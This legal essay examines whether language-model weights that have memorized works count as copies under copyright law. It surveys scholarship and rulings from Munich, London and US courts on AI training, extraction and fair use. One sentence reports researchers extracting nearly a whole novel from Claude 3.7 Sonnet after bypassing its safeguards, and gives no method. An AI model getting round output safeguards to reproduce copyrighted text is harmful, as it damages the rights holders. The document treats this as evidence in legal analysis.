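OpenAI's response to the *New York Times* focused on the prompts, suggesting that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate articles or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen made the same point by joking about suing a toothpick company, since anyone who measures a toothpick precisely enough and converts the digits into letters can find that day's lead article in it.

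Cooper and Grimmelmann reply by asking where the text comes from. A person who reads an article off a toothpick needs the article to know where to measure, so the text doesn't come from the toothpick. Similarly, a program that repeats whatever the user types can output any text, but only because the user supplies it. By contrast, most texts are impossible to get out of a language model. When ChatGPT continued a *Times* investigation of New York's taxi industry for hundreds of words that were not in the prompt, with only scattered differences from the original, those words must have come from the weights.

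On this view, a model can be a copy before anyone can prove it. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE buried papyrus scrolls. People found them about 275 years ago but could not unroll them without destroying them, and researchers have only recently begun to read them with tomography and machine learning. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the scrolls were copies all along. The Act supports the comparison because it also applies the phrase "now known or later developed" to the machines people use to read a copy. No known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something in its training data, so a developer might be unable to say which works its own product copies.

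Cooper and Grimmelmann do not claim that such a copy infringes. The memorized work may be out of copyright, like Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, or the developer may have a licence. They would also rather a court excuse the copying as fair use than deny that the model reproduces what it has memorized.

### The user's part in extraction

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Elkin-Koren and her co-authors argue that extracting a copyrighted text from a model doesn't prove that the model is a copy of it. They accept that the weights hold information about the training data. But they think Cooper and Grimmelmann leave out the role of the user, who has to start the extraction, choose a specific prompt and often supply part of the text.

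Their legal support comes from cases about automatic systems. In 1995 a court held that the internet provider Netcom had not directly infringed merely because its system made temporary copies of the plaintiffs' works. In 2004 an appeals court held that owning a machine that others use to make illegal copies is not enough for direct liability. The Second Circuit ruled similarly on Cablevision, a cable company that let subscribers record programmes on its servers. It held that the subscribers made the recordings, because they pressed the button and the system responded automatically.

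These cases could help a company whose customer deliberately extracts a novel, because a court might hold the customer responsible for the text on the screen. They offer much less support for the claim that the weights are not a copy. Cablevision's recordings were copies regardless of who pressed the button, and the judges had to decide only who had made them. Meta, not its users, chose the books and ran the training that put the Harry Potter novel into Llama's weights. Meta could reply that it never meant to store any particular book, but it still did far more than an internet provider that passes on customers' messages.

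The paper's better objection concerns retrieval. Ordinary software opens a PDF or an MP3 and reproduces the work exactly, whereas extracting a work from a model is unreliable and depends on what the researcher already knows. The paper compares extraction to experiments that reconstruct the picture a person is looking at from a brain scan. The software fills gaps in the signal with what it has learned about natural images, so the result doesn't establish that the brain contains a copy of the picture. The paper proposes that researchers look for a neutral method that, like a PDF reader, needs no knowledge of the document it opens. It accepts that some models hold copies, such as a very simple kind that keeps all its training examples and looks up the nearest one.

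Cooper's six-token experiment comes close to meeting their standard, since the program was given only the opening of the Harry Potter novel and its chapter headings. The six tokens worked much like a file name, which identifies a document but contains hardly any of it. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B looks like a copy of that novel. The test is much harder to meet for books that researchers have recovered only in short pieces, by supplying text from the book each time.

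Some legal scholars would go further and exclude technical copies altogether. Oren Bracha argues that Cooper and Grimmelmann focus on the physical side of copying, which he considers separate from the expression that copyright protects. American courts have not gone that far in the reverse-engineering cases. The Ninth Circuit counted Accolade's disassembled files as copies, even though their only use was technical, and then excused them as fair use.

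### Lee's output requirement

Lee accepts that a model may have stored a copy of a work, but he thinks that a purely internal copy should not infringe unless the model also produces an infringing output. He gives these reasons:

- Training serves a transformative purpose.
- Text that stays inside a model does not replace the original in the market.
- Courts have allowed databases that hold exact copies of millions of books.
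- An owner has to prove that the model memorized her own work, and evidence that models generally memorize some text is not enough.
- People who know a poem by heart do not infringe until they produce a copy and distribute it.

The points about purpose, the market and databases are arguments for fair use, which matters only if there is a copy to excuse. They are therefore compatible with Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, as is the point about proof. Only the comparison with human memory would show that there is no copy, and it is the weakest of the five because nobody can duplicate a person's memory and publish it for download, as Meta did with Llama's weights.

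Lee also relies on Judge Chhabria, who in 2023 dismissed a claim that the Llama models themselves were adaptations of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria said the claim would mean putting the model next to Sarah Silverman's book and calling them similar, which "makes my head explode". He was rejecting the theory that a model infringes every book it was trained on, which is much broader than a claim about one novel that the model can recite. In 2024 another California court distinguished his ruling in a suit by artists who alleged that image generators store "compressed copies" of their pictures, but the court still required proof of substantial similarity.

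The effect of Lee's rule also depends on who must have obtained the output. If a researcher's extraction is enough, the rule changes little in practice, because copyright owners already prove memorization that way. If an ordinary customer must have received the text, a company could publish a model containing a complete novel and face no claim over the weights until that happened.

### Four hard examples

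A model's weights can be compared to a compressed file. A ZIP archive preserves every letter of a novel, and a JPEG is still a copy of a photograph even though it discards detail that people hardly notice. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web, but Cooper and Grimmelmann add that the blur is uneven. Compression has lost little or nothing of the passages a model has memorized, while other passages have left no recoverable wording.

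A JPEG opens in standard software without any information from the user, while a model does not. A computer can also list the pictures in a folder, but nobody can list the works in a model, because training spreads each one across weights that also serve other purposes. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider this irrelevant to the definition of a copy, which depends on what people can get out of an object. They are probably right, since a library without a catalogue still contains its books. But a claim is much harder to prove without a list of the works.

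Elkin-Koren and her co-authors say that an encrypted PDF is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, even though it contains as much information as the readable version. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition seems to lead to the same result if the key is lost for good, because nobody can reconstruct the document. The two views differ when someone may eventually be able to recover the text. Llama 3.1 70B contains passages of this kind, which a user would expect to see about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If a court treated them as copies, Meta would be responsible for text that nobody can currently get from the model.

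This example is less helpful to a company that relies on refusals and filters, because the company can turn off its own filters and train away the refusals. The company is like a publisher that has the key to the encrypted e-books on its own computers, and those e-books are still copies.

The standard extraction test gives the model 50 tokens and checks the next 50, so only the second half of the passage can have come from the weights. Elkin-Koren's team raises this objection to experiments that extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* with prompts taken from the novel. The objection is a good reason to doubt that readers would use a model this way, but not that the weights hold the text. As the test window moves through a book, the words in one prompt are the words the model has to supply in another test, and Llama 3.1 70B could supply almost all of the Harry Potter novel.

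Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model can contain a memorized passage even if it outputs the passage only once in a thousand attempts, because the randomness comes from the process that picks the tokens, while the weights stay the same. Similarly, a music player that chooses at random from a thousand songs will start with a particular song about once in a thousand tries, but the song is on the player all the time.

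The comparison is imperfect because a song is either on the player or not, whereas a model may give a passage's exact wording a probability close to one or only slightly higher than a model not trained on it would. One measure of the difference is how many yes-or-no hints a user would have to give to get the exact wording. For a passage of about 37 words, about ten hints would be enough if the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), compared with about 50 at one in 10¹⁵. Cooper and Grimmelmann concede that courts may have to draw a line somewhere on a scale like this.

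### Munich and London

Two European courts ruled on AI models within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, won against OpenAI. In London, the picture agency Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
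| Court | Munich Regional Court | High Court of England and Wales |
| Works | Lyrics of nine German songs | Photographs |
| Claim about the model | Its weights contain the lyrics | Its weights are an "infringing copy", whether or not they contain photographs |
| Main provision | Section 16 of the German Copyright Act, the reproduction right | Section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, on imported articles |
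| Finding | The memorized lyrics are reproductions in the model | The model never contained a copy, so it is not an infringing copy |
| Appeal | Pending at the end of July 2026 | Before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 |

The Munich court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics because ChatGPT had produced them in response to simple prompts, and they were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. In the court's view, it did not matter under section 16 that the weights were only probability values, because people could make the lyrics perceptible with technical means. Elkin-Koren and her co-authors say the court adopted the view that a model can itself be a copy.

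German law allows copying for automated analysis under the text and data mining exception in section 44b of the same Act. The court held that this exception did not cover lyrics that remained in the model afterwards. The developers' argument from intermediate copying depends on the same distinction between copying a work to analyze it and retaining the work, and the court found that OpenAI's model had retained the lyrics of those nine songs.

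The London case did not decide whether unlicensed training infringes British copyright (University of London, *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law*, 2026). Getty withdrew its claim about the training itself during the trial, because Stability had trained the model outside the UK. Getty still claimed that Stability had imported and distributed an infringing copy. According to the barrister Laura Adde (2026), Getty argued in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK.

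Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that Getty relied on a reading of section 27(3) that does not require a copy. Getty did not argue that the model was a copy or contained one. On that reading, the contents of the finished product are irrelevant, so if Connectix's copying had been unlawful, its program would have been an infringing copy of Sony's BIOS even though it contained none of Sony's code.

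The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a model can be an "article" although it is intangible, but she held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, by the law firm Sidley, quotes her statement that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works.

This finding is weak evidence about memorization, because Getty did not try to prove the opposite. It also covers only Getty's pictures. In 2023, researchers recovered a nearly exact copy of one training photograph from an early version of Stable Diffusion by typing the name of the woman in it, Ann Graham Lotz. That photograph was not among the works in the case, so a court could accept both that result and Smith's finding.

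Both courts also considered who was responsible for what the models produced. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because Stable Diffusion generated pictures with its watermark. Smith held Stability responsible for the watermarked pictures, not the user who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. The Munich court likewise held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics. These results are the opposite of what the argument from the user's choices would suggest, though trade mark law has its own rules and neither court was applying American law.

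Neither ruling is final. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" a matter "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The law firm Burges Salmon thinks the main question is whether an intangible article must store an actual copy of a work. Getty was due to argue its appeal in the week of November 9, 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Smith's reading stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it. If Getty wins, an owner could sue over an imported model without showing that it memorized anything. Otherwise, owners will have to prove, as GEMA did, that their own works are in the weights.

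OpenAI's appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that the same Munich court had also ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, an AI music generator. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The court barred Suno from reproducing certain works or training on them without permission. That judgment is not final either.

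German courts will also have to follow any ruling on the question from the EU's highest court. In November 2026 an adviser to that court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges may disagree with their adviser, and liability for an answer would not settle whether the model's weights are a copy.

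### One work at a time

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, whether a model is a copy depends on the work in question. Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of the Harry Potter novel and of *The Great Gatsby*, whose American copyright has expired. On the evidence so far, it is not a copy of *Sandman Slim* beyond a few fragments, and Pythia 12B is not a copy of the Harry Potter novel in any substantial sense. A model may also be a copy of only part of a work, such as the opening chapter.

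Many complaints make broad claims about memorization. The *New York Times* alleged that each of OpenAI's models "embodies many unauthorized copies or derivatives" of its articles, in a passage quoted by Authors Alliance. Music publishers suing Anthropic cite an internal report that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". Even with that evidence, each publisher still has to show that Claude memorized a lyric it owns. In a class action for thousands of authors, the court would have to test each book or find a reliable way to estimate the results.

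If the weights are shown to contain a copy, a court must still consider fair use, and it may excuse even a complete copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare memorized text that never reaches a user with the scanned pages that Google permanently blocked. Google won on fair use even though those pages were certainly copies.

### Distributing a model

The Copyright Act gives owners a separate exclusive right to distribute copies of their works to the public. When a company runs its model on its own computers and sells access, this right matters mainly for the output, because customers never receive the weights. If a company publishes its weights and they are a copy of a novel, each download gives someone a copy of the novel and also makes a new one on that person's computer. A website that hosts the file for the company could also face a distribution claim.

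Developers could respond that a model is more like a printing plate than a book. Section 503 of the Act, on seizing and destroying infringing articles, seems to support them because it lists "copies" separately from plates, moulds, master tapes, negatives and other articles that can be used to make copies. The distinction would matter because the distribution right covers only copies. But Cooper and Grimmelmann doubt that a court would let someone escape liability by selling a photograph as a negative instead of a print. In their view, a negative is both a copy and a means of making more, and so is a model that has memorized a work.

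### Remedies against a model

A court that finds infringement can award damages, forbid further use, and order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether a model is a copy or a plate makes little difference for destruction, since section 503 covers both.

The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work. A court may order this but doesn't have to, and the scale of the destruction would weigh against ordering it. One novel takes up only a tiny share of a large model, but nobody can reliably remove it without damaging the rest, so an order to destroy the copy would in practice mean destroying the whole model or retraining it. A judge who thought this excessive could instead order the company to filter the model's output, but the copy would stay in the weights.

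Lee calculates that the *Times* could recover between $7.5 billion and $300 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. If the infringement was wilful, it could recover up to $1.5 trillion, three times the $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in September 2025. His figures correspond to about ten million registered works at $750, $30,000 and $150,000 each, and the total would fall if the court treated articles published together as one work.

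Whether the weights are a copy affects this total mainly if the court finds that the training was fair use. If the training was unlawful, the newspaper can claim for every article in the training data, memorized or not. If only the copies in the weights infringed, it can claim only for the articles it proves the model memorized. For 1,000 articles, damages would ordinarily range from $750,000 to $30 million, with a maximum of $150 million for wilful infringement.

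Some writers would prefer to avoid such orders. Authors Alliance accepts that models contain authors' works and thinks the works should stay there, with strong legal protection for people who use AI privately and noncommercially. It contrasts this with Sag's prediction that companies will combine safeguards with licences and pay owners for permission to turn particular safeguards off. An owner who could credibly ask a court to destroy a model could negotiate a much higher price for that permission.

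## How American courts have applied the analogy to AI training

American judges have not yet had to decide whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work, as the Munich court did for song lyrics. The judges in the three leading US rulings on AI training and fair use relied on other grounds. In one, the judge assumed that the finished model had kept compressed copies of the books it was trained on, and the developer still won on training. In another, the developer lost even though its product never showed users any of the copied text.

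Both results suggest that the argument from intermediate copying does not depend mainly on the retention premise. The judges paid more attention to why the developer wanted the works and, in the case the developer lost, to whether it needed them.

The rulings differ in authority. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* reached the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Trial judges in San Francisco decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, and other judges do not have to follow those rulings. Both judges had to follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions in *Sega* and *Connectix*, because their court is in that circuit.

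### A search engine trained on headnotes

Nobody owns the text of American court opinions. Thomson Reuters sells access to them through Westlaw, a research service whose editors add headnotes, which are short statements of each legal point in an opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarizes.

ROSS Intelligence wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain language. Its search engine answered each question with passages from a collection of about ten million opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the system was not generative AI and would not create any new expression.

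ROSS hired LegalEase to write examples that would train its software to match legal questions with the passages that answer them. LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers built many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote.

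Suppose a headnote said that a landlord must repair a broken heater within a reasonable time. The memo might turn that sentence into a question and offer the linked passage as the "great" answer. ROSS would then have taken both the editor's wording and the editor's judgment about which passage supports the point.

ROSS's own expert found that the memo questions closely resembled 2,830 headnotes but differed a lot from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude that the writers had copied 2,243 headnotes. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute the copying or its responsibility for its contractors' actions.

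If retention were the test, ROSS would have had a stronger case than Accolade, whose games kept a little of Sega's code. ROSS's customers received only court opinions, which anyone may copy.

### Judge Bibas's change of mind

Bibas ruled on the case twice. In 2023 he said the reverse-engineering decisions would help ROSS if its software had only studied patterns of language in the headnotes to find quotations from opinions, but not if ROSS had used the headnotes' text to make the software reproduce the creative drafting of Westlaw's editors. He left a jury to decide which description was right.

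In that ruling, the court treated the premise that the copying was aimed at unprotected material as a question of fact. Answering it would have required evidence of what the software had learned, and language-model developers find that kind of evidence hard to supply.

The case never reached a jury. Shortly before the trial, Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in the District of Delaware, decided that his first ruling had not gone far enough. He postponed the trial and invited both sides to file new motions. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on the 2,243 headnotes. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first time an American court had reached a conclusion on fair use and AI training data.

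ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes and that its software had turned them into numerical data. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* reports that Bibas rejected this defence, relying on *Warhol* and distinguishing *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle*. The last three cases concerned computer code, which the copiers had needed to copy to reach the underlying ideas, whereas ROSS had no such need. Bibas also found that ROSS had used the headnotes to build a research tool that would compete with Westlaw, so its purpose was too close to that of the original.

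Bibas no longer treated what the software had learned as relevant. He still found that the second factor favored ROSS, because headnotes are not very creative, and that the third did too, because ROSS had not made the headnotes available to the public. But the purpose of the use and the market harm outweighed both factors. The harm included damage to a potential market for Thomson Reuters's headnotes as training data.

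Matthew Sag, who had criticized Judge Bibas for setting the software cases aside too quickly, tried to explain why Bibas treated ROSS differently from Google and HathiTrust. The closest explanation he found was that ROSS's search engine retrieved opinions in response to questions, much as Westlaw's headnotes lead lawyers to opinions. The Third Circuit later developed this reasoning, which is based on the product's purpose.

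### What the Third Circuit decided

Bibas let ROSS appeal before a trial on the remaining issues, which included whether some of the copyrights had expired. ROSS had already gone out of business. It closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

A panel heard the appeal on June 11, 2026. According to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript, ROSS's lawyer, Mr. Davies, opened by asking for a summary reversal. He relied on the same court's April decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes* and said the ruling against ROSS called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution".

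MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* reported that the judges seemed sceptical about *Sega* and *Connectix*. Judge Bove pointed out that the engineers in those cases were reverse-engineering code, whereas ROSS already had the opinions behind the headnotes and chose not to use them. ROSS's lawyer, Davies, accepted that ROSS and Westlaw were the same at some level, but said that ROSS's neural network worked in a fundamentally different way. Thomson Reuters's lawyer, Dale Cendali, urged the court to look at purpose instead of technology.

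On September 29 the court ruled for Thomson Reuters. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes her fair use reasoning in detail. She acknowledged that using headnotes in training was arguably a slightly different purpose from showing them to lawyers. But both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best".

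That phrase is close to the Ninth Circuit's description of Connectix's product as "modestly transformative", and Connectix also competed with the company whose work it copied. The results differed because Connectix could not learn how Sony's BIOS worked without copying it, whereas ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions and used the headnotes because they were faster. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court said, as Brinsa quotes it.

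This is consistent with *Connectix*, even though the copier's engineer in that case had also admitted to taking the easier route. That admission concerned how many times the engineers copied a program they had to copy at least once, whereas ROSS did not have to copy the headnotes at all.

The Third Circuit also addressed *Google Books*, which partly answers Sag's complaint about the trial ruling. Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books. ROSS's product, by contrast, sent nobody to Westlaw. ROSS priced it in line with Westlaw, advertised it as an alternative, and hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms did switch.

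The appeals court was less favourable to ROSS on the third factor than Bibas had been. ROSS said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000 headnotes, ten times as many as the ruling covered, but the small share did not persuade the court. It treated each headnote as a complete work and reasoned that ROSS had taken more than it needed because it needed none. Bibas had counted it in ROSS's favour that the public never saw the headnotes. After the appeal, a developer in the Third Circuit can rely less on keeping copied text from the public if it had no good reason to copy it.

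Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026) reports that the court found harm to both the value of the headnotes and their potential markets. The second fair use factor slightly favored ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual. ROSS lost despite arguing that its copying would widen access to the law.

The court briefly considered how the copier got its material, an issue that had defeated Atari. Brinsa describes a footnote in which the court recounts that ROSS tried to use the Westlaw login of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee also asked about an account while posing as a solo practitioner. The court said that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters in fair use, counted against ROSS. The Federal Circuit had been much stricter with Atari.

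ROSS also pointed the Third Circuit to a statement by the Justice Department. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The government's approach in the OpenAI litigation, which separates internal copying from output, would have favoured ROSS because its output contained none of Westlaw's material. The Third Circuit instead judged the copying by the product ROSS meant to build with it.

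The decision's reach is uncertain. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in other AI cases almost immediately. A company that trains a chatbot can argue that its purpose is much broader than that of any book. It would have more trouble if it trained a specialized product on one rival's material, especially if free material would have been enough. The court also left open whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly, because none of the 2,243 headnotes in the case did.

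### The judge who assumed that Claude kept the books

Authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic over the books it used to train its Claude models. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup considered Anthropic's training separately from the library of books it had built to supply the training.

Anthropic wanted "all the books in the world" and planned to keep them "forever". It downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Later it bought printed books, removed the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It then copied selected books from this collection into training sets, cleaned up the text and converted it into tokens.

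Alsup assumed in the authors' favour that each finished model retained "compressed" copies of the books it had trained on, and that it had memorized them closely enough to recite them. Judges usually make such assumptions in favour of a party they may rule against without a trial. Alsup did not test the assumption or decide whether such a model would be a copy under the Copyright Act.

Even with that assumption, Alsup held that the training was fair use and highly transformative. He compared Claude with a person who reads the modern classics, memorizes them, and then writes in a blend of the best styles, which copyright does not forbid. The comparison does not address intermediate copying, the central issue in *Sega*, because a reader who memorizes a novel makes no copies along the way, while Anthropic made several. But Alsup had addressed those copies separately, finding that the volume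 of text was reasonably necessary for the training.

What reached the public mattered more for the retention premise. Anthropic had put software between the model and its customers to filter requests and answers, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given anyone an infringing copy of their books. Alsup wrote that they would have a different case if it had. Anthropic therefore won in the same way as Google, by keeping copied text away from readers, but it had to prove much less. Google's safeguards had withstood weeks of determined searching, while Alsup could rely on the absence of any allegation that Claude's outputs infringed.

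Later evidence suggests that omission mattered. Ahmed's team extracted almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. The result may have little bearing on the three plaintiffs' books, but an author whose book was extracted in this way could bring the different case that Alsup described.

Alsup treated the library more strictly. He found that scanning books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each scan replaced the paper copy and took up less space, but that downloading pirated copies to fill a permanent library was not. Anthropic had kept books it decided not to train on, so training could not explain the whole collection. Alsup also doubted that a company could ever justify taking a pirated copy of a book it could have bought, even if it immediately used the copy for training and then deleted it.

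In Alsup's view, discarding a copy does not excuse how the company got it, and the Federal Circuit took a similar position in *Atari*.

The claims over the pirated library would have gone to trial, but in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle them, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review either part of the ruling.

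### Fifty words from Llama

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025, two days after Alsup's ruling. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued Meta for using their books to train Llama. Chhabria also found the training fair and highly transformative, but he disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning and rejected one of the premises that Meta had borrowed from the software cases.

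Meta said that it wanted only the functional elements of the books, the statistical relationships among words, and not their creative expression. Chhabria answered that Llama learned from word order, word choice, grammar and syntax, which are how people express ideas. The second factor therefore favoured the authors. He did not say that every pattern in Llama's weights is protected, which would be much harder to defend. Meta won the case even though Chhabria rejected its argument that it sought only unprotected material.

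On necessity he was more generous to Meta than the Third Circuit would be to ROSS. He thought it reasonable for Meta to copy whole books because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one. That explains why Meta copied all of each book it used, but not why it needed these authors' books rather than others, which was closer to the question on which ROSS lost.

Under the fourth factor, Chhabria considered how much of the authors' books Llama could reproduce. He relied on an expert's tests, in which Llama produced no more than 50 words from any of the books, even when given prompts designed to make it repeat its training data. He concluded that Llama could not output enough of the books to harm their sales.

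For Kadrey's own novel *Sandman Slim*, Chhabria's figure agrees with the research on open-weight models, in which Cooper and colleagues could extract only tiny fragments. But they also found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a large part of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. That finding and Chhabria's figure may both be right, because the researchers' sliding-window test can show that a model holds most of a book even if no single answer is longer than about 37 words. Chhabria's figure measures how long a passage the testers could get from Llama, so it is little evidence of how many passages Llama holds.

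The distinction matters because Chhabria was asking whether anyone would use Llama instead of buying the book. Passage length is a sensible measure for that question, and using it resembles Judge Leval's reasoning about scattered snippets. A court asking whether Llama's weights are a copy would need the other measure. The 50-word limit also holds only for the plaintiffs' books as the expert tested them, since Llama 3.1 70B can write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel.

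Chhabria also rejected as circular the argument that Meta had harmed the authors by not paying for a training licence. He thought they had a much better argument, which they barely made, that even a model that has memorized nothing can help people produce endless competing books and so reduce demand for human-written ones. He called this market dilution and said it would often defeat fair use.

Judge Alsup dismissed the concern that AI training would lead to a flood of competing works, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Judge Chhabria replied that a classroom is nothing like a product with which one person can generate countless competing works. Because the plaintiffs in Chhabria's case lost for lack of evidence, Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* describes his opinion as a roadmap for other authors.

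Dilution is the greatest threat these cases have raised to the analogy with Accolade. The Ninth Circuit did not count competition from works of the same type against Accolade. Under Chhabria's theory, such competition counts against a developer, at least when a machine makes the competing works in enormous numbers, so a developer could satisfy the retention premise completely and still lose.

The two California judges also disagreed about pirated sources. Meta had downloaded books from unauthorized libraries, and Chhabria held that this did not defeat its defence, because the downloading served the training and the court should judge them together. He postponed a claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them. He limited his ruling to the thirteen plaintiffs and said it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

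The table sets the three rulings side by side.

| Ruling | Premises that decided it | Retention | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Third Circuit, 2026), developer lost | Purpose and necessity. ROSS built a rival to Westlaw and could have used free opinions. | Users never saw the headnotes, but this did not excuse the copying. | How the reasoning applies to generative AI |
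| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (trial court, 2025), developer won on training | Purpose. Alsup found the training highly transformative. | Alsup assumed that the models kept compressed copies. | What happens if users receive infringing text |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (trial court, 2025), developer won on training | Purpose, together with the authors' lack of evidence on market harm. Chhabria rejected the unprotected-target premise. | Tests produced no more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. | Whether evidence of market dilution would defeat fair use |

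### Song lyrics and the question of need

*Concord v. Anthropic* is closer to the different case Alsup had in mind, because the music publishers complain about lyrics Claude has written out for users as well as about training. In March 2026, they asked Judge Eumi Lee for a ruling without a full trial (Concord Music Group, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic filed its own motion in April.

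According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks these lawsuits, Anthropic argues that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any output of the lyrics by Claude. Courts in Munich and London rejected versions of the second argument. It would not help Anthropic defend the copies it made for training, which no user requested.

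In August, the publishers replied that Anthropic had undermined its own fair use defence by saying it had no particular need for their lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). They argue that a developer that could have done without the works cannot say it had to copy them.

The publishers' argument that Anthropic did not need their particular lyrics is strong after *ROSS*, but on a strict reading it would have defeated Accolade too. Although Accolade had to copy somebody's protected code, it had no particular need for the three Sega games it studied, and the Ninth Circuit did not make it justify the choice. The publishers' better point is that Anthropic could apparently have left out lyrics and still trained a capable model. Anthropic can answer that every group of owners could say the same, and that a developer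 who left out all their works would have very little recent text.

The publishers also challenge the purpose premise by arguing that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the lyrics. If Anthropic wanted Claude to supply lyrics on request, it was using them for much the same purpose as a website that licenses and displays them. The outputs alone are weak evidence of that intention, since a model can memorize a widely repeated song without anyone wanting it to, but they are better evidence that Claude retained the lyrics.

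Lee heard the motions in October. At the first hearing she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also wondered how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case. At the second hearing she was frustrated that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, and she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

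The case is difficult for Lee because it combines several uses. Claude might recite a whole song, write a new one that borrows a few lines, or answer a question about a songwriter without quoting anything. The Second Circuit faced a simpler version of this problem in *TVEyes*, where it could separate searching from playback. If Lee separates the outputs in the same way, she could find the training fair for some purposes and still hold Anthropic liable for recited lyrics.

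On November 4, 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that the publishers may amend their complaint, so the dismissal did not settle whether training on lyrics is fair use.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

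Judge Sidney Stein has the largest group of cases. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations each asked him for summary judgment in the news litigation, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI filed a separate motion against the book authors, who sought partial summary judgment in Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026).

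Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns what ChatGPT shows people. In the news cases, it counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, the source of the disputed 0.00012% rate. Against the authors, it said that at most 0.00007% of conversation logs contained text regurgitated from their books, and the passages were typically a few dozen words long. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes those figures. The second rate is about one conversation in 1.4 million.

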